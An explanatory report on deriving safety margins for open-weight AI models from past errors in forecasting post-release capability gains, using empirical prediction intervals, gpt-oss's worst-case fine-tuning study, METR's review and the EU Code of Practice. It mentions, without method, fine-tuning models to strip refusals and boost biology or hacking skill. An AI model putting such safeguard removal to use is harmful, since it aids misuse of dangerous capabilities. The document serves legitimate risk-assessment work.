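# Deriving forecast error distributions from the record of capability gains in open-weight AI models

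## What is a forecast error for a released model, and how do past errors become a margin?

A large language model's weights, also called parameters, are billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and change the model. Models published this way are called open-weight models, and they include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer can later take the files off its own site but cannot delete the copies other people hold, so the release is irreversible.

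Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but awkward to use for much else. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through a problem or act through other software. "Post-training enhancement" means anything that raises performance after pretraining. It includes this further training, fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples, tools such as a browser or a debugger, surrounding software that plans and checks the model's work (a "scaffold"), and using more computation on each answer. Once the weights are public, outsiders can do all of this without the developer's help.

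A developer can test a model competently, report the result honestly, and still find a year later that the model can do more than the report allowed for. One response is to measure how far off the estimates for earlier releases were, because the size of those misses is evidence about how far off the next estimate will be. Forecasters in other fields have known how to turn past misses into error margins for more than fifty years, and the arithmetic is easy. Most of the difficulty is in assembling a set of past misses good enough to base a margin on, and for open-weight models that set is small.

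### Why an estimate of present capability is not enough

If users find a new way to get dangerous help from a model that a company serves from its own machines, the company can filter requests, close accounts or switch the model off. Its estimate at launch therefore has to hold only until the next review. An estimate for an open-weight model has to hold for as long as people use the weights, because correcting it later doesn't change the copies people already have.

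*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the later gains into three kinds by source.

- **Inference gain** comes from more computation at the time of answering, for instance through longer chains of reasoning or many attempts in parallel. One such technique, recursive self-aggregation, brought the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
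- **Systems gain** comes from what people build around a model, or from fine-tuning it for a narrow use. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a "zero day", a software flaw that the software's maker did not know about.
- **Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something that the developer and its testers never had, such as classified data, government-held expertise or specialised hardware.

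Tests before release miss much of this, and better testing would only partly help. A scaffold costs little compared with pretraining, so many people can afford to look for a good one, and the developer may not find the best one before launch. Once someone has found a method that works, it spreads freely. The developer cannot test for asset gain at all, because it does not hold the asset. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do in absolute terms. A forecaster can work with that question because it specifies a budget and a time limit.

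The same paper considers the objection that a weak model stays weak whatever software surrounds it, and that many of the best-known demonstrations of gains from such software used models at or near the frontier. It replies that improving widely accessible models still increases the number of people who can do harm, even if the most capable models don't improve. That seems right, but the paper also remarks that elaborate agent systems can bring increasing returns when the underlying model is already very competent, which is more troubling for forecasting. If so, gains seen on older models would be a poor guide to gains on stronger ones.

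*Position* argues from examples and offers no distribution of gain sizes. It recommends that researchers produce one by estimating and forecasting the difference between base models and their enhanced states. It expects this to work better for some gains than for others. Inference gain has emerging scaling laws, which are regular curves relating computation to performance. Systems gain is harder to extrapolate, and for asset gain even the present level is hard to establish. Any margin built from public measurements will therefore be more reliable for some gains than for others. It may help predict what hobbyists, companies and university groups will achieve with a set of weights, but be of very little help in predicting what a state laboratory with secret data will achieve.

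The three kinds also leave out improvements in standard post-training, which matter for open weights. Goemans and colleagues count standard post-training as part of the model, which makes sense when a single developer does all of it before launch. But when a developer publishes a base model, outsiders can do the standard post-training too, and can do it better a year later than anyone could at release. Here, that improvement counts as a gain like any other.

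European regulators have already asked for an allowance of this sort. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The code appeared on 10 July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The chairs of the drafting groups had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

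Under Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, each signatory defines measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, incorporating a "safety margin" that must account for uncertainty in the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. The Code's example of uncertainty in the sources of risk is "capability improvements after the time of assessment". Its examples for the assessments are tests that fail to draw out what the model can do and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

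These are examples in brackets, not separate duties, but together they come close to describing a margin that a company derives from its past errors in predicting later capability. The drafters gave no formula, no probability that the margin should achieve and no minimum number of past assessments, so a signatory could satisfy the wording with a paragraph explaining its judgement.

Other parts of the chapter show why the margin matters more when the weights are public. Under Measure 4.2, a company that finds the risk unacceptable, or expects to soon, must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Under Measure 7.6, it must update its report to the AI Office if further post-training, new tools or more inference computation materially undermine its case for release. If the margin for a hosted model proves too small, the company can notice and act. Recalling an open-weight model removes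 it from the official download page but doesn't remove the copies people already have. Measure 5.1 offers a partial remedy by listing initially withholding the parameters as a possible mitigation. A company that hosts a model for six months before publishing the weights can observe part of the capability gain while it can still decide not to publish them.

The code could also, in principle, generate the data for a better margin. Under Measure 7.2, companies document the margins they used, and under Measure 3.5, they monitor what their models turn out to do, using suggested sources such as public leaderboards and software repositories. A forecast error can be calculated by comparing an estimate with a later measurement. But the reports go to the AI Office, and a company may send them through a secure channel instead of publishing them. Coverage would also be incomplete, because the Commission's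 list of signatories includes Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which have released open weights, but not Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, the Chinese developers whose models lead the open-weight field in data from the research organisation Epoch AI.

### The error and its sign

Some definitions are needed before anything can go into a calculation. The pre-release estimate is what the developer or an evaluator stated, before release, about how capable the model was or could become. Realised capability is the best performance that anyone has measured on the released weights, with any enhancement, by a stated date. The time from release to that date is the horizon. Two differences follow:

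gain = realised capability − score measured at release

forecast error = realised capability − pre-release estimate

Suppose a model scores 40 points on a test at release, and the developer writes that enhancements might bring it to 50. Twelve months later, the best result on the same weights is 58. The gain is 18 points and the forecast error is +8. If the best result had been 47, the gain would have been 7 and the error −3. A developer that makes no allowance for enhancement is treating the release score as its forecast, so its error equals the gain. Otherwise the two should be kept separate, because a developer may correctly forecast a large gain, or confidently predict no further improvement and miss a modest one.

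The error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the estimate was too low, which is the dangerous direction here. Lee and Scholtes (2013) use the same order in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, a general study of error margins. Some forecasters subtract the outcome from the forecast instead, so anyone who pools errors from several sources has to check which order each one uses. A single reversed sign can make the worst underestimate in the collection look like the largest overestimate.

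Realised capability is the *best* result so far, so it can rise over time but never fall. An error is therefore hard to interpret without its horizon. A developer's estimate for a model may be right at three months and badly wrong at twenty-four.

One shortcut would be to borrow an existing figure, Epoch AI's estimate of how far the best open-weight models trail the best models of any kind on an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and an average gap of 7 index points. In its update for January to 28 May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

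To get the newer figure, the analysts identified the best open-weight model available on each day in the period. They then found the most recent date on which that model was not significantly worse than the leading model of the time. This criterion is lenient, because the open model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled data sets. If its central estimate had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The analysts also warn that they may be understating the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

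All this is informative about the field, but it is not a gain, because it compares different models. In the 2026 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. These models came from separate training runs, so the difference between their scores doesn't show what somebody will get out of Kimi K2.6 a year after its release. Similarly, the gap closed completely for a while in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B drew level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this happened because Meta published new weights, not because any Llama model already in circulation became more capable.

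A lag of four months is relevant to a different decision, because it suggests how long the world would wait for comparable capability in downloadable form if one developer held back. It is the wrong quantity for setting a margin on a particular set of weights. It could make the margin too large because it includes the effect of fresh pretraining, which most outsiders cannot afford to add to an old model. It could also make the margin too small because it leaves out gains such as a new scaffold that improves the performance of last year's weights on one dangerous task.

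### From past errors to a margin

The technique for turning errors into a margin comes from forecasting time series, such as monthly sales or exchange rates. Williams and Goodman introduced it in 1971. According to Gardner (1988), the forecaster fits a model to the early part of a series, forecasts the next values, and records the errors. The forecaster then adds one more observation, refits the model, and repeats the process until the data run out, which yields a set of errors from actual forecasts. Gardner called the procedure so tedious that nobody appeared to have reported using it since 1971, but that was a limitation of 1980s computers. Lee and Scholtes re-examined it with modern simulations and gave the conditions under which it works. They call the resulting margin an empirical prediction interval.

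Carried over to open-weight models, the steps are these:

1. For each past release, write down the estimate as it stood before release.
2. Choose one horizon, say twelve months, and find the realised capability at that horizon.
3. Subtract the estimate from the realised capability to get the forecast error.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
5. Pick the error that a chosen share of the list does not exceed. This is a quantile of the errors, and it is the margin.
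6. Add the margin to the estimate for the new model.

Lee and Scholtes's interval has a lower and an upper bound, because a company that forecasts sales cares about forecasts that are too high as well as too low. A safety margin needs only the upper bound. Coverage is the share of cases in which the outcome stays below that bound, and the aim is for it to match the bound's stated level.

In the first step, the estimate must predate the evidence. Errors from such estimates are called "out-of-sample", as opposed to the residuals that remain after someone fits a model to data already in hand. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* compares theoretical intervals with actual outcomes for 1,001 time series from a forecasting contest. When the methods were fitted to known data, about the right percentage of observations fell outside the intervals. When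 the same methods had to forecast, the percentage outside was much higher than the theory predicted for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. Similarly, if someone reconstructs estimates for an AI model after learning which scaffold worked, the errors will be too small.

The method corrects a bias without anyone having to diagnose it. If evaluators regularly guess too low by about the same amount, their past errors will centre on that amount instead of on zero, and a quantile of those errors will include the correction. In one simulation, Lee and Scholtes added a constant bias, equal to one standard deviation of the random noise, to an otherwise sensible forecasting model. Conventional intervals, which assume an unbiased model, were supposed to contain 80% of outcomes one step ahead but contained 59%, while empirical intervals contained 78%.

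A second advantage, which matters even more for AI, is that the forecaster can arrive at the forecast in any way, whether by formula or by expert judgement. A developer's view of what its model might become is mostly judgement. In the version that Lee and Scholtes prove, the underlying process must be stationary, roughly meaning that its statistical behaviour does not drift over time, and the forecaster must use a fixed-length window of past data. Under these conditions, the coverage approaches the right value as the number of errors grows.

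The method's drawback, which they also describe, is that the width of the interval does not depend on the model being forecast. A small chat model and a large model trained for long autonomous tasks would get the same margin from the same list of errors, even if everyone involved expected the second to gain far more. The margin can therefore be right on average across releases but too small for the ones that matter. Splitting the list by type of model would help if the list were long.

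For illustration, here is a record of past releases. **It is invented: the numbers describe no real models.** Twelve open-weight models each had a pre-release estimate and a measurement twelve months later, and the forecast errors, in order, were:

−0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.6

Errors are expressed as base-10 logarithms of compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match an enhancement's effect. An error of 0.3 means the enhancements were equivalent to about twice as much computation as the estimate allowed for, and an error of 1.6 means about forty times as much. The one negative error is for a model that gained slightly less than its developer expected.

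Ten of the twelve errors are positive, and their mean is 0.37, so the invented developers guessed low by a factor of about 2.3 on average. Most of the errors are small, and the median is 0.25, a factor of 1.8. The last model's error is large, evidently because somebody found something that the developer had not imagined.

To pick the quantile, Lee and Scholtes multiply the number of errors, k, by the target share, p, round down, add one, and take the error at that position in the sorted list. For a 95% margin with 12 errors, 12 × 0.95 = 11.4, which rounds down to 11, so the margin is the twelfth error, 1.6. If the developer of a new model estimates that a year of enhancement will be worth a factor of 10, which is 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, the bound is 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6, or a factor of about 400.

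The same rule for 99% gives 12 × 0.99 = 11.88, which rounds down to 11 and again selects the twelfth error. The 95% and 99% margins are therefore the same number, and neither is correct.

### How many cases a bound needs

We can judge how reliable the largest past error is as a margin from the ranking of the errors alone, without using their sizes. This requires one assumption, exchangeability, which means that swapping the new release with any past one would not change the probabilities. The errors can have any size and any distribution, and they can be correlated as long as no release has a special position. The assumption fails if the new model is more open to enhancement than the old ones were, or if evaluators have changed their methods.

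Take n past errors and the one still to come, n + 1 in all, and suppose for the moment that no two are equal. Under exchangeability every ordering of the n + 1 values is equally likely, so the new error is as likely as any other to be the largest. Hence

P(new error exceeds all n past errors) = 1/(n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the new error falls below the r-th smallest past error with probability r/(n + 1). Ties are not a problem, because they can only lower the probability that the new error strictly exceeds the largest past error.

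For the largest past error to serve as a 95% bound, 1/(n + 1) must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least 19. For a 99% bound, n must be at least 99. These bounds are "distribution-free" because their derivation does not depend on the shape of the distribution. They hold exactly at any sample size, whereas Lee and Scholtes's result describes what happens as the sample grows.

With twelve errors, the next one exceeds the largest with probability 1/13, or 7.7%. The margin of 1.6 is therefore a 92.3% bound. To get 95% one would need the error at position 0.95 × 13 = 12.35, which means the thirteenth, and there is no thirteenth. Without further assumptions the twelve-error record supports no 95% bound at all, however large a number one is willing to add. The upper end of the record supports the following:

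| Margin (log10 units) | Position in the record | Factor in training compute | Chance that the next error is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9th of 12 | 2.5 | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 10th | 3.2 | 23.1% |
| 0.8 | 11th | 6.3 | 15.4% |
| 1.6 | 12th | 40 | 7.7% |

Going from the second-to-last row to the last halves the risk and multiplies the margin by more than six. The larger margin depends entirely on one model. If its developer had not recorded an estimate, the record would have eleven entries and its largest error would be 0.8. The rule would then assign a margin of 0.8 an exceedance probability of 1/12, or 8.3%, and a reader who saw only that probability would hardly notice that the margin had shrunk.

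Twelve cases are enough to calculate a 95% bound if we assume a shape for the error distribution. One version of Lee and Scholtes's method assumes the errors are normally distributed, so it needs only their mean and standard deviation. For the invented record these are 0.37 and 0.44, and the 95% bound is 0.37 + 1.645 × 0.44, or about 1.1. That is a factor of 12, while the largest observed error was a factor of 40. The calculation is correct if the errors are normal, but twelve errors, one of them nearly three standard deviations above the mean, are weak evidence that they are.

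The figure 1/(n + 1) is an average over all the records that chance could have produced, and a particular record may happen to contain no large errors. If the errors are independent draws from a single distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability, the probability that all n of them fall below the distribution's true 95th percentile is 0.95 to the power n. When that happens, the largest past error is too low to be a 95% bound for the next case. The probability of this is 54% with twelve errors and 38% with nineteen, and it falls below 5% only with 59 or more. Nineteen cases are therefore enough for a regulator who wants 95% coverage on average across many releases, but one who wants to be fairly sure that a particular margin gives at least 95% coverage needs about three times as many.

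Simulations of time series support the same conclusion. Lee and Scholtes mostly used series of 120 observations, which gave them 81 to 90 forecast errors, depending on the horizon. Even with a correctly chosen model and normal noise, their empirical 80% intervals covered only 78% of outcomes one step ahead and 73% ten steps ahead for one of the processes they tested. They judged the method fairly robust for samples of more than 120 observations. An 80% interval is also much easier to estimate than a 95% or 99% bound, because it depends on the outer tenth of the errors at each end, where a sample of ninety still has about nine values.

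Forecasters can't collect AI cases faster by sampling more often, as they can with exchange rates, because each case needs a new model, an estimate that somebody wrote down in time, and a year of waiting. Seven more such releases would bring the invented record to nineteen cases, and the largest error among them would then serve as a 95% bound. A 99% bound would need ninety-nine cases, eighty-seven more than the record has now.

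## What exactly was predicted before release?

For each of the twelve errors in the invented record, a developer had written down a numerical estimate before release. Real releases seldom come with such a number. Developers usually publish the model's test scores, some figures on how often it refuses harmful requests, and a conclusion about whether release is acceptable. None of these is a prediction of how well the same weights will perform in a year, after other people have worked on them. The analyst therefore has to choose a substitute for the forecast, and that choice can change the error by more than the later enhancements do.

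### What developers publish in place of a forecast

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Meta compared it with three existing open-weight models, found that it mostly did no better, and placed it within the "moderate" risk threshold of the company's own framework. The testers assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so they did not test fine-tuning it for harm.

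Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar assessment of a model about sixteen times as large. Reflection rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, which means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders relative to comparable open-weight models.

Both verdicts compare a model with other models, so neither gives a number to subtract from a later score. Suppose every open-weight model, including Beam, gains ten points on a virology test over the next year. The verdict "limited" would still be correct, but an estimate of Beam's score would be ten points too low.

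OpenAI went further for gpt-oss, the main case here. In the OpenAI study behind that release, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observed that the developers of earlier open-weight models such as Gemma and Llama 3 had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates describe the released version, not what an attacker could turn it into. The OpenAI team found little earlier work to build on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, still list testing under deliberate tampering as an open problem, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires such testing. No one seems to have counted how many releases include a numerical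 forecast of later capability, but the share is probably very small, because researchers are still asking for the tests that such a forecast would need.

### Five things that could count as the estimate

Almost every model has a default score, which the developer measures on the version it releases, but even this is rarely a single number. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model scores 50.4% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, at its low reasoning setting and 92.5% at its high one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scores from 5.2% (low setting, no tools) to 19.0% (high setting, with tools). An analyst who records the low figure will later count as a capability gain a large improvement that any user could have had on the first day by changing a setting.

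Refusals cause a worse version of the same problem. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a private copy to comply and to do better at biology, and that copy scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. Part of the increase came from knowledge the model already had.

A developer can also fine-tune the model as an attacker would and report the resulting score. This comes closest to answering the budget-limited question that Goemans and colleagues recommend. Fine-tuning is expensive, and the result depends on how hard the developer tried.

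A third candidate is a statement that the model does not reach some threshold. If s is the best score before release, T the threshold and y the realised capability, this statement places the estimate between s and T, so the forecast error lies between y − T and y − s. For example, if s is 40, T is 54 and someone later gets a score of 50 from the model, the error is between −4 and +10. The statement was true, but the estimate behind it may have been ten points too low, so it would be a mistake to score a true threshold statement as an error of zero. For a safety margin, the cautious choice is the upper end, y − s, which is the same error one gets by using the tested score and ignoring the threshold. If the developer gives no score, the interval has no lower end and the error has no upper limit.

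An outside evaluator's figure has the advantage of coming from someone who is not releasing the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, over a week in April 2026. The later version scored 53.2% on its World Class Biology test. The older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2%, but only on the questions it agreed to answer, and it refused about 16% of them. If refusals counted as wrong answers, its score would be about 53%, level with the newer model. Because the treatment of refusals changes the score by about ten points, an outside figure is of little use without the scoring rule. The evaluator may also have tested a version that differs from the one the developer releases.

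The last resort is to reconstruct an estimate afterwards by a fixed rule, such as "the release score plus the average gain of other models". Hindsight can bias the rule. It can also bias the choice of test, because people remember the tests that later showed something notable.

A third leak occurs when the rule adds the mean gain of all n cases to each release score. Each case's own outcome is then part of its estimate, which shrinks its error to (n − 1)/n of what it would have been with the mean of the other cases. Every error is 8% too small with twelve cases and 20% too small with five. Computing the mean for each release only from outcomes known before that release prevents this.

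### What OpenAI estimated for gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, and the safety work concentrated on the larger, gpt-oss-120b. According to the model card, the default model does not reach OpenAI's indicative thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A version that OpenAI had fine-tuned for harm also does not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, according to the card. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

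The evidence for the second statement comes from Wallace and colleagues, who trained a near-final version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. They compared the results mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High.

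| Test | Human reference | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological threat questions | about 20% (experts) | above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% (expert consensus) | below the experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in lab protocols) | 54% (expert consensus) | below the experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | below the experts and o3 |
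| Four SecureBio tests, on average | not comparable | similar to o3, about 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | none | 3 points below o3 |
| Five simulated networks to attack | none | no scenario solved unaided |

The fine-tuning raised many biology scores substantially. It hardly helped in cybersecurity, where the improvement on professional challenges was within statistical noise. Other methods of improving the model's cybersecurity performance added no more than four points.

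The study's closest approach to a real numerical forecast is in an appendix. The team fitted the share of professional challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts with the curve

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α allows for the fact that repeated attempts resemble each other. From this they estimated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts per challenge. Anyone with the weights and the same challenges could check that.

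The other results are measurements, and OpenAI said that higher scores were possible. The model card describes the cybersecurity scores as likely lower bounds, because better surrounding software could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues add that their training data were limited and that further pretraining might bring further gains. Treating these scores as forecasts is therefore the analyst's interpretation, and a positive error would not show that OpenAI had made a false claim.

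The two documents also rank the models differently on the tacit knowledge test. In the study, the fine-tuned model is one point ahead of o3, while in the model card o3 has the highest score. The study used a near-final version and the card used the released one, and according to the study, the numbers are not exactly comparable. A one-point difference doesn't matter much, but an analyst needs to decide beforehand which document counts.

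The team acknowledges that it fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models in the comparison, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. The worst case for those three models is therefore higher than their scores in the study. This strengthens the finding that gpt-oss adds little to what was already available, but it also makes the scores poor estimates of the other models' worst case.

### What METR asked for

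OpenAI had outsiders review the method before release, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations, limited to things OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and marked six as highly urgent. METR's account of the review appeared in October 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it under a nondisclosure agreement.

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. OpenAI's o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a model's result there might decide whether it counted as High. METR asked for robustness checks on the test, fine-tuning more relevant to it, plots of performance against computation per answer, a clearer description of the attacker, and refusal rates before and after fine-tuning. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented all five. The checks mattered because an earlier version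 of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected that version and reran every model.

METR's sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for calling a model High, and OpenAI met it only in part. OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them, and it describes the final decision as holistic. This is a serious gap in a record of forecast errors, because without knowing the threshold T for "does not reach High", nobody outside the company can use a later score to show that the statement was wrong, or by how much.

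OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers and acted on 11. It declined one to use better surrounding software in all the tests because it expected limited further gains, which is also a forecast, though not a numerical one. The published version of the study has to serve as the record of what was predicted, because OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential. METR's review originally mentioned differences between the draft and the final study, but METR removed the passage for that reason.

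### A forecast without an outcome

Other developers have since tested gpt-oss-120b on some of the same benchmarks. Meta reports scores of 48.1% (±8.8) on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 40.7% (±8.3) on the text-only part of its Virology Capabilities Test and 47.4% (±6.2) on its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. Reflection AI included the model in its comparison for Beam, in which 13 open-weight models scored between 48.3% and 61% on the human pathogen test.

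Both companies ran the model as OpenAI had released it, so they repeated the default measurement. Checking the forecast requires a score for a version of gpt-oss that outsiders have trained further, and sixteen months after release, no such score on these tests appears to have been published.

Many people work on the weights. Casper and colleagues report that users download gpt-oss-120b from the model-sharing site Hugging Face over 3 million times a month, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. But a modified copy adds to the record only if somebody runs it on the original test and publishes the score, and people who modify models for their own use have no reason to do that.

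The tests and the way they are scored have also varied. SecureBio's World Class Biology had 70 questions when OpenAI used it and 96 when Reflection did, and the text-only virology set grew from 101 to 107. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Meta counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, while *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) averaged over three runs. A model that solves a challenge one time in ten would average 10% on it over many runs but have a 65% chance of full credit if given ten independent attempts.

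### How the baseline sets the error

An older experiment on a closed model shows how much the starting point matters. In 2024 METR tested a series of GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and question answering. With simple surrounding software, the base model succeeded on 5% (±2) of the tasks. The June 2023 version, after OpenAI's post-training, reached 30% (±6). METR then added better prompts and tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions brought the result to 38% (±6), but this increase was not statistically significant.

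If the realised capability is 38%, the forecast error depends on which score is treated as the estimate. The error is +33 points using the base model's score and +8 points using the score after OpenAI's post-training, though the latter error may actually be zero. A developer that had done METR's work before release would have an error of zero.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's capability dramatically once somebody has competently fine-tuned it as an agent. The evidence is modest. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, without the weights, so outsiders with an open-weight model might do better. But METR also spent only a day or two on the base model's agent and left out some kinds of task on which a GPT-4 agent always failed, both of which probably exaggerate the gaps. The sizes of these gaps may not hold for models released in 2026, but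 the choice of baseline affects the measured gain in the same way for any model.

### Why a constant shift does no harm

The final bound does not require the analyst to find the right baseline, provided that every case uses the same kind of baseline.

Let past release i have the estimate eᵢ and the realised capability yᵢ, so that its error is dᵢ = yᵢ − eᵢ. The margin m is the r-th smallest error, for whichever r gives the target probability. With e as the estimate for the new model, the bound is e + m. Now add the same constant c to every estimate, including the new one:

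- each error becomes yᵢ − (eᵢ + c) = dᵢ − c;
- subtracting c from all the errors leaves their order unchanged, so the r-th smallest is now m − c;
- the new bound is (e + c) + (m − c) = e + m, the same as before.

This is the automatic bias correction seen in Lee and Scholtes's simulation. The argument also holds for a margin calculated as the mean error plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

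It fails whenever the baselines differ between cases. If, for example, every past model behaved exactly like GPT-4 in METR's experiment, and the new model will too, the right bound is 38.

| Estimate used for past models | Estimate used for the new model | Margin | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score (5) | Base score (5) | 33 | 38 |
| Post-trained score (30) | Post-trained score (30) | 8 | 38 |
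| Base score (5) | Post-trained score (30) | 33 | 63 |
| Post-trained score (30) | Base score (5) | 8 | 13 |

The third row is too cautious by 25 points. The last row is dangerous because its bound of 13 is far below what the model will do. An analyst would make the same kind of mistake by collecting forecast errors from developers who fine-tune their models as an attacker would and adding the resulting margin to a new model's default score.

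Mixing baselines within the past record is harder to notice. If baselines were assigned to releases at random, with the same odds for the new release, the cases would remain exchangeable and the coverage would hold, though the margin would be wide. In practice, the baseline depends on the developer's budget, its caution and the release date. The new model may differ from the old ones in all of these, so the coverage may not hold.

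Real shifts vary because post-training adds more to some models than to others. Two consistent baselines can therefore give somewhat different bounds, and the better baseline is the one that leaves the errors less spread out. A base score is usually a poor baseline by this measure, because the error then includes everything the developer's own post-training added as well as what outsiders added later.

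### Noise in both numbers

The estimate and the outcome are both measurements, and each contains some chance. If u is the noise in the outcome and v the noise in the estimate, the error that goes into the record is the true error plus u − v. When the noise is unrelated to the true error,

Var(recorded error) = Var(true error) + Var(u) + Var(v) − 2 Cov(u, v)

Meta's interval of ±8.8 points on the human pathogen test implies a standard error of about 4.5. Two independent measurements with that standard error will differ by more than 12.4 points one time in twenty, even if the model has not changed. If the true errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, this measurement noise will raise the standard deviation of the recorded errors to about 8, and a 95% margin that assumes normal errors will grow from 8.2 to 13.3 points.

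Published error ranges measure different things. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on the human pathogen test as 64.7% (±0.2). The test has about 100 questions, so the choice of questions alone would produce a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the ±0.2 presumably covers only the variation between repeated runs. Meta's interval covers both sources of error. The narrower range is more relevant when the later test uses the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises both scores and most of that effect cancels in the subtraction (the covariance term above). Less of it cancels when the questions have changed.

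Some of the widening belongs in the margin, because the new model's estimate will also be noisy and the bound has to allow for that. Noise in the past outcomes, however, makes a bound on true capability too wide, although it belongs in a bound on the next *measured* score.

Noise can also shift the errors in one direction, because realised capability is a maximum. If ten groups test equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 4.5 points, the highest score will be about 7 points above the true value on average. Developers who report their own best result produce the opposite shift, because they raise the estimate and so lower the error. Meta, for instance, tried a range of system prompts and reported the highest performance it observed in each area.

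### Rules to fix in advance

Most of these problems are manageable if the analyst writes down the coding rules before looking at any outcome. A workable set would be:

1. Use only documents that were public on the day of release, and save copies. If a model card and a technical study disagree, use the one about the released version.
2. Make the default score the main estimate for every case, including the new model, at the highest reasoning setting the developer offers. It is a low baseline, but a consistently low baseline costs little and almost every release has one.
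3. Put scores from the developer's own fine-tuning in a separate column. Once enough releases have them, they can form a second record, for use only with new models that have had comparable fine-tuning.
4. Count only answered questions, or use a version that does not refuse. If the only available score consists mostly of refusals, enter it as missing and not as zero.
5. Enter a threshold statement as an interval. If the developer has not published the threshold, enter no number for it.
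6. Require the same questions, tools and number of attempts before and after. Where they differ, rerun the released weights under the later conditions, which is possible for open-weight models as long as the weights are available.
7. Record the standard error of both scores, what it covers, and how many results the best one came from.
8. Mark every reconstructed estimate. Somebody who has not seen the later results should write the rule, and it should apply to all cases that lack a contemporary figure.
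9. Keep a release in the list even if no later measurement exists, with the outcome left blank.

The sixth rule has a drawback, since a rerun today produces a result that nobody stated before release. But the rerun measures what the released model could do under the new conditions, without later enhancements, so hindsight affects it much less than a reconstructed forecast. Under these rules, gpt-oss-120b would have a default score and a fine-tuned score on each of SecureBio's four tests, but no usable threshold and no recorded outcome.

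## On what scale can gains from different models be compared?

A record built by those rules would mix gains on virology questions, hacking challenges and mathematics problems, in different units and from different starting points. The analyst has to put these gains on one scale to get a single margin from them. The choice of scale determines the size of each error and can change the order of the errors, so it can affect even a margin that depends only on ranks.

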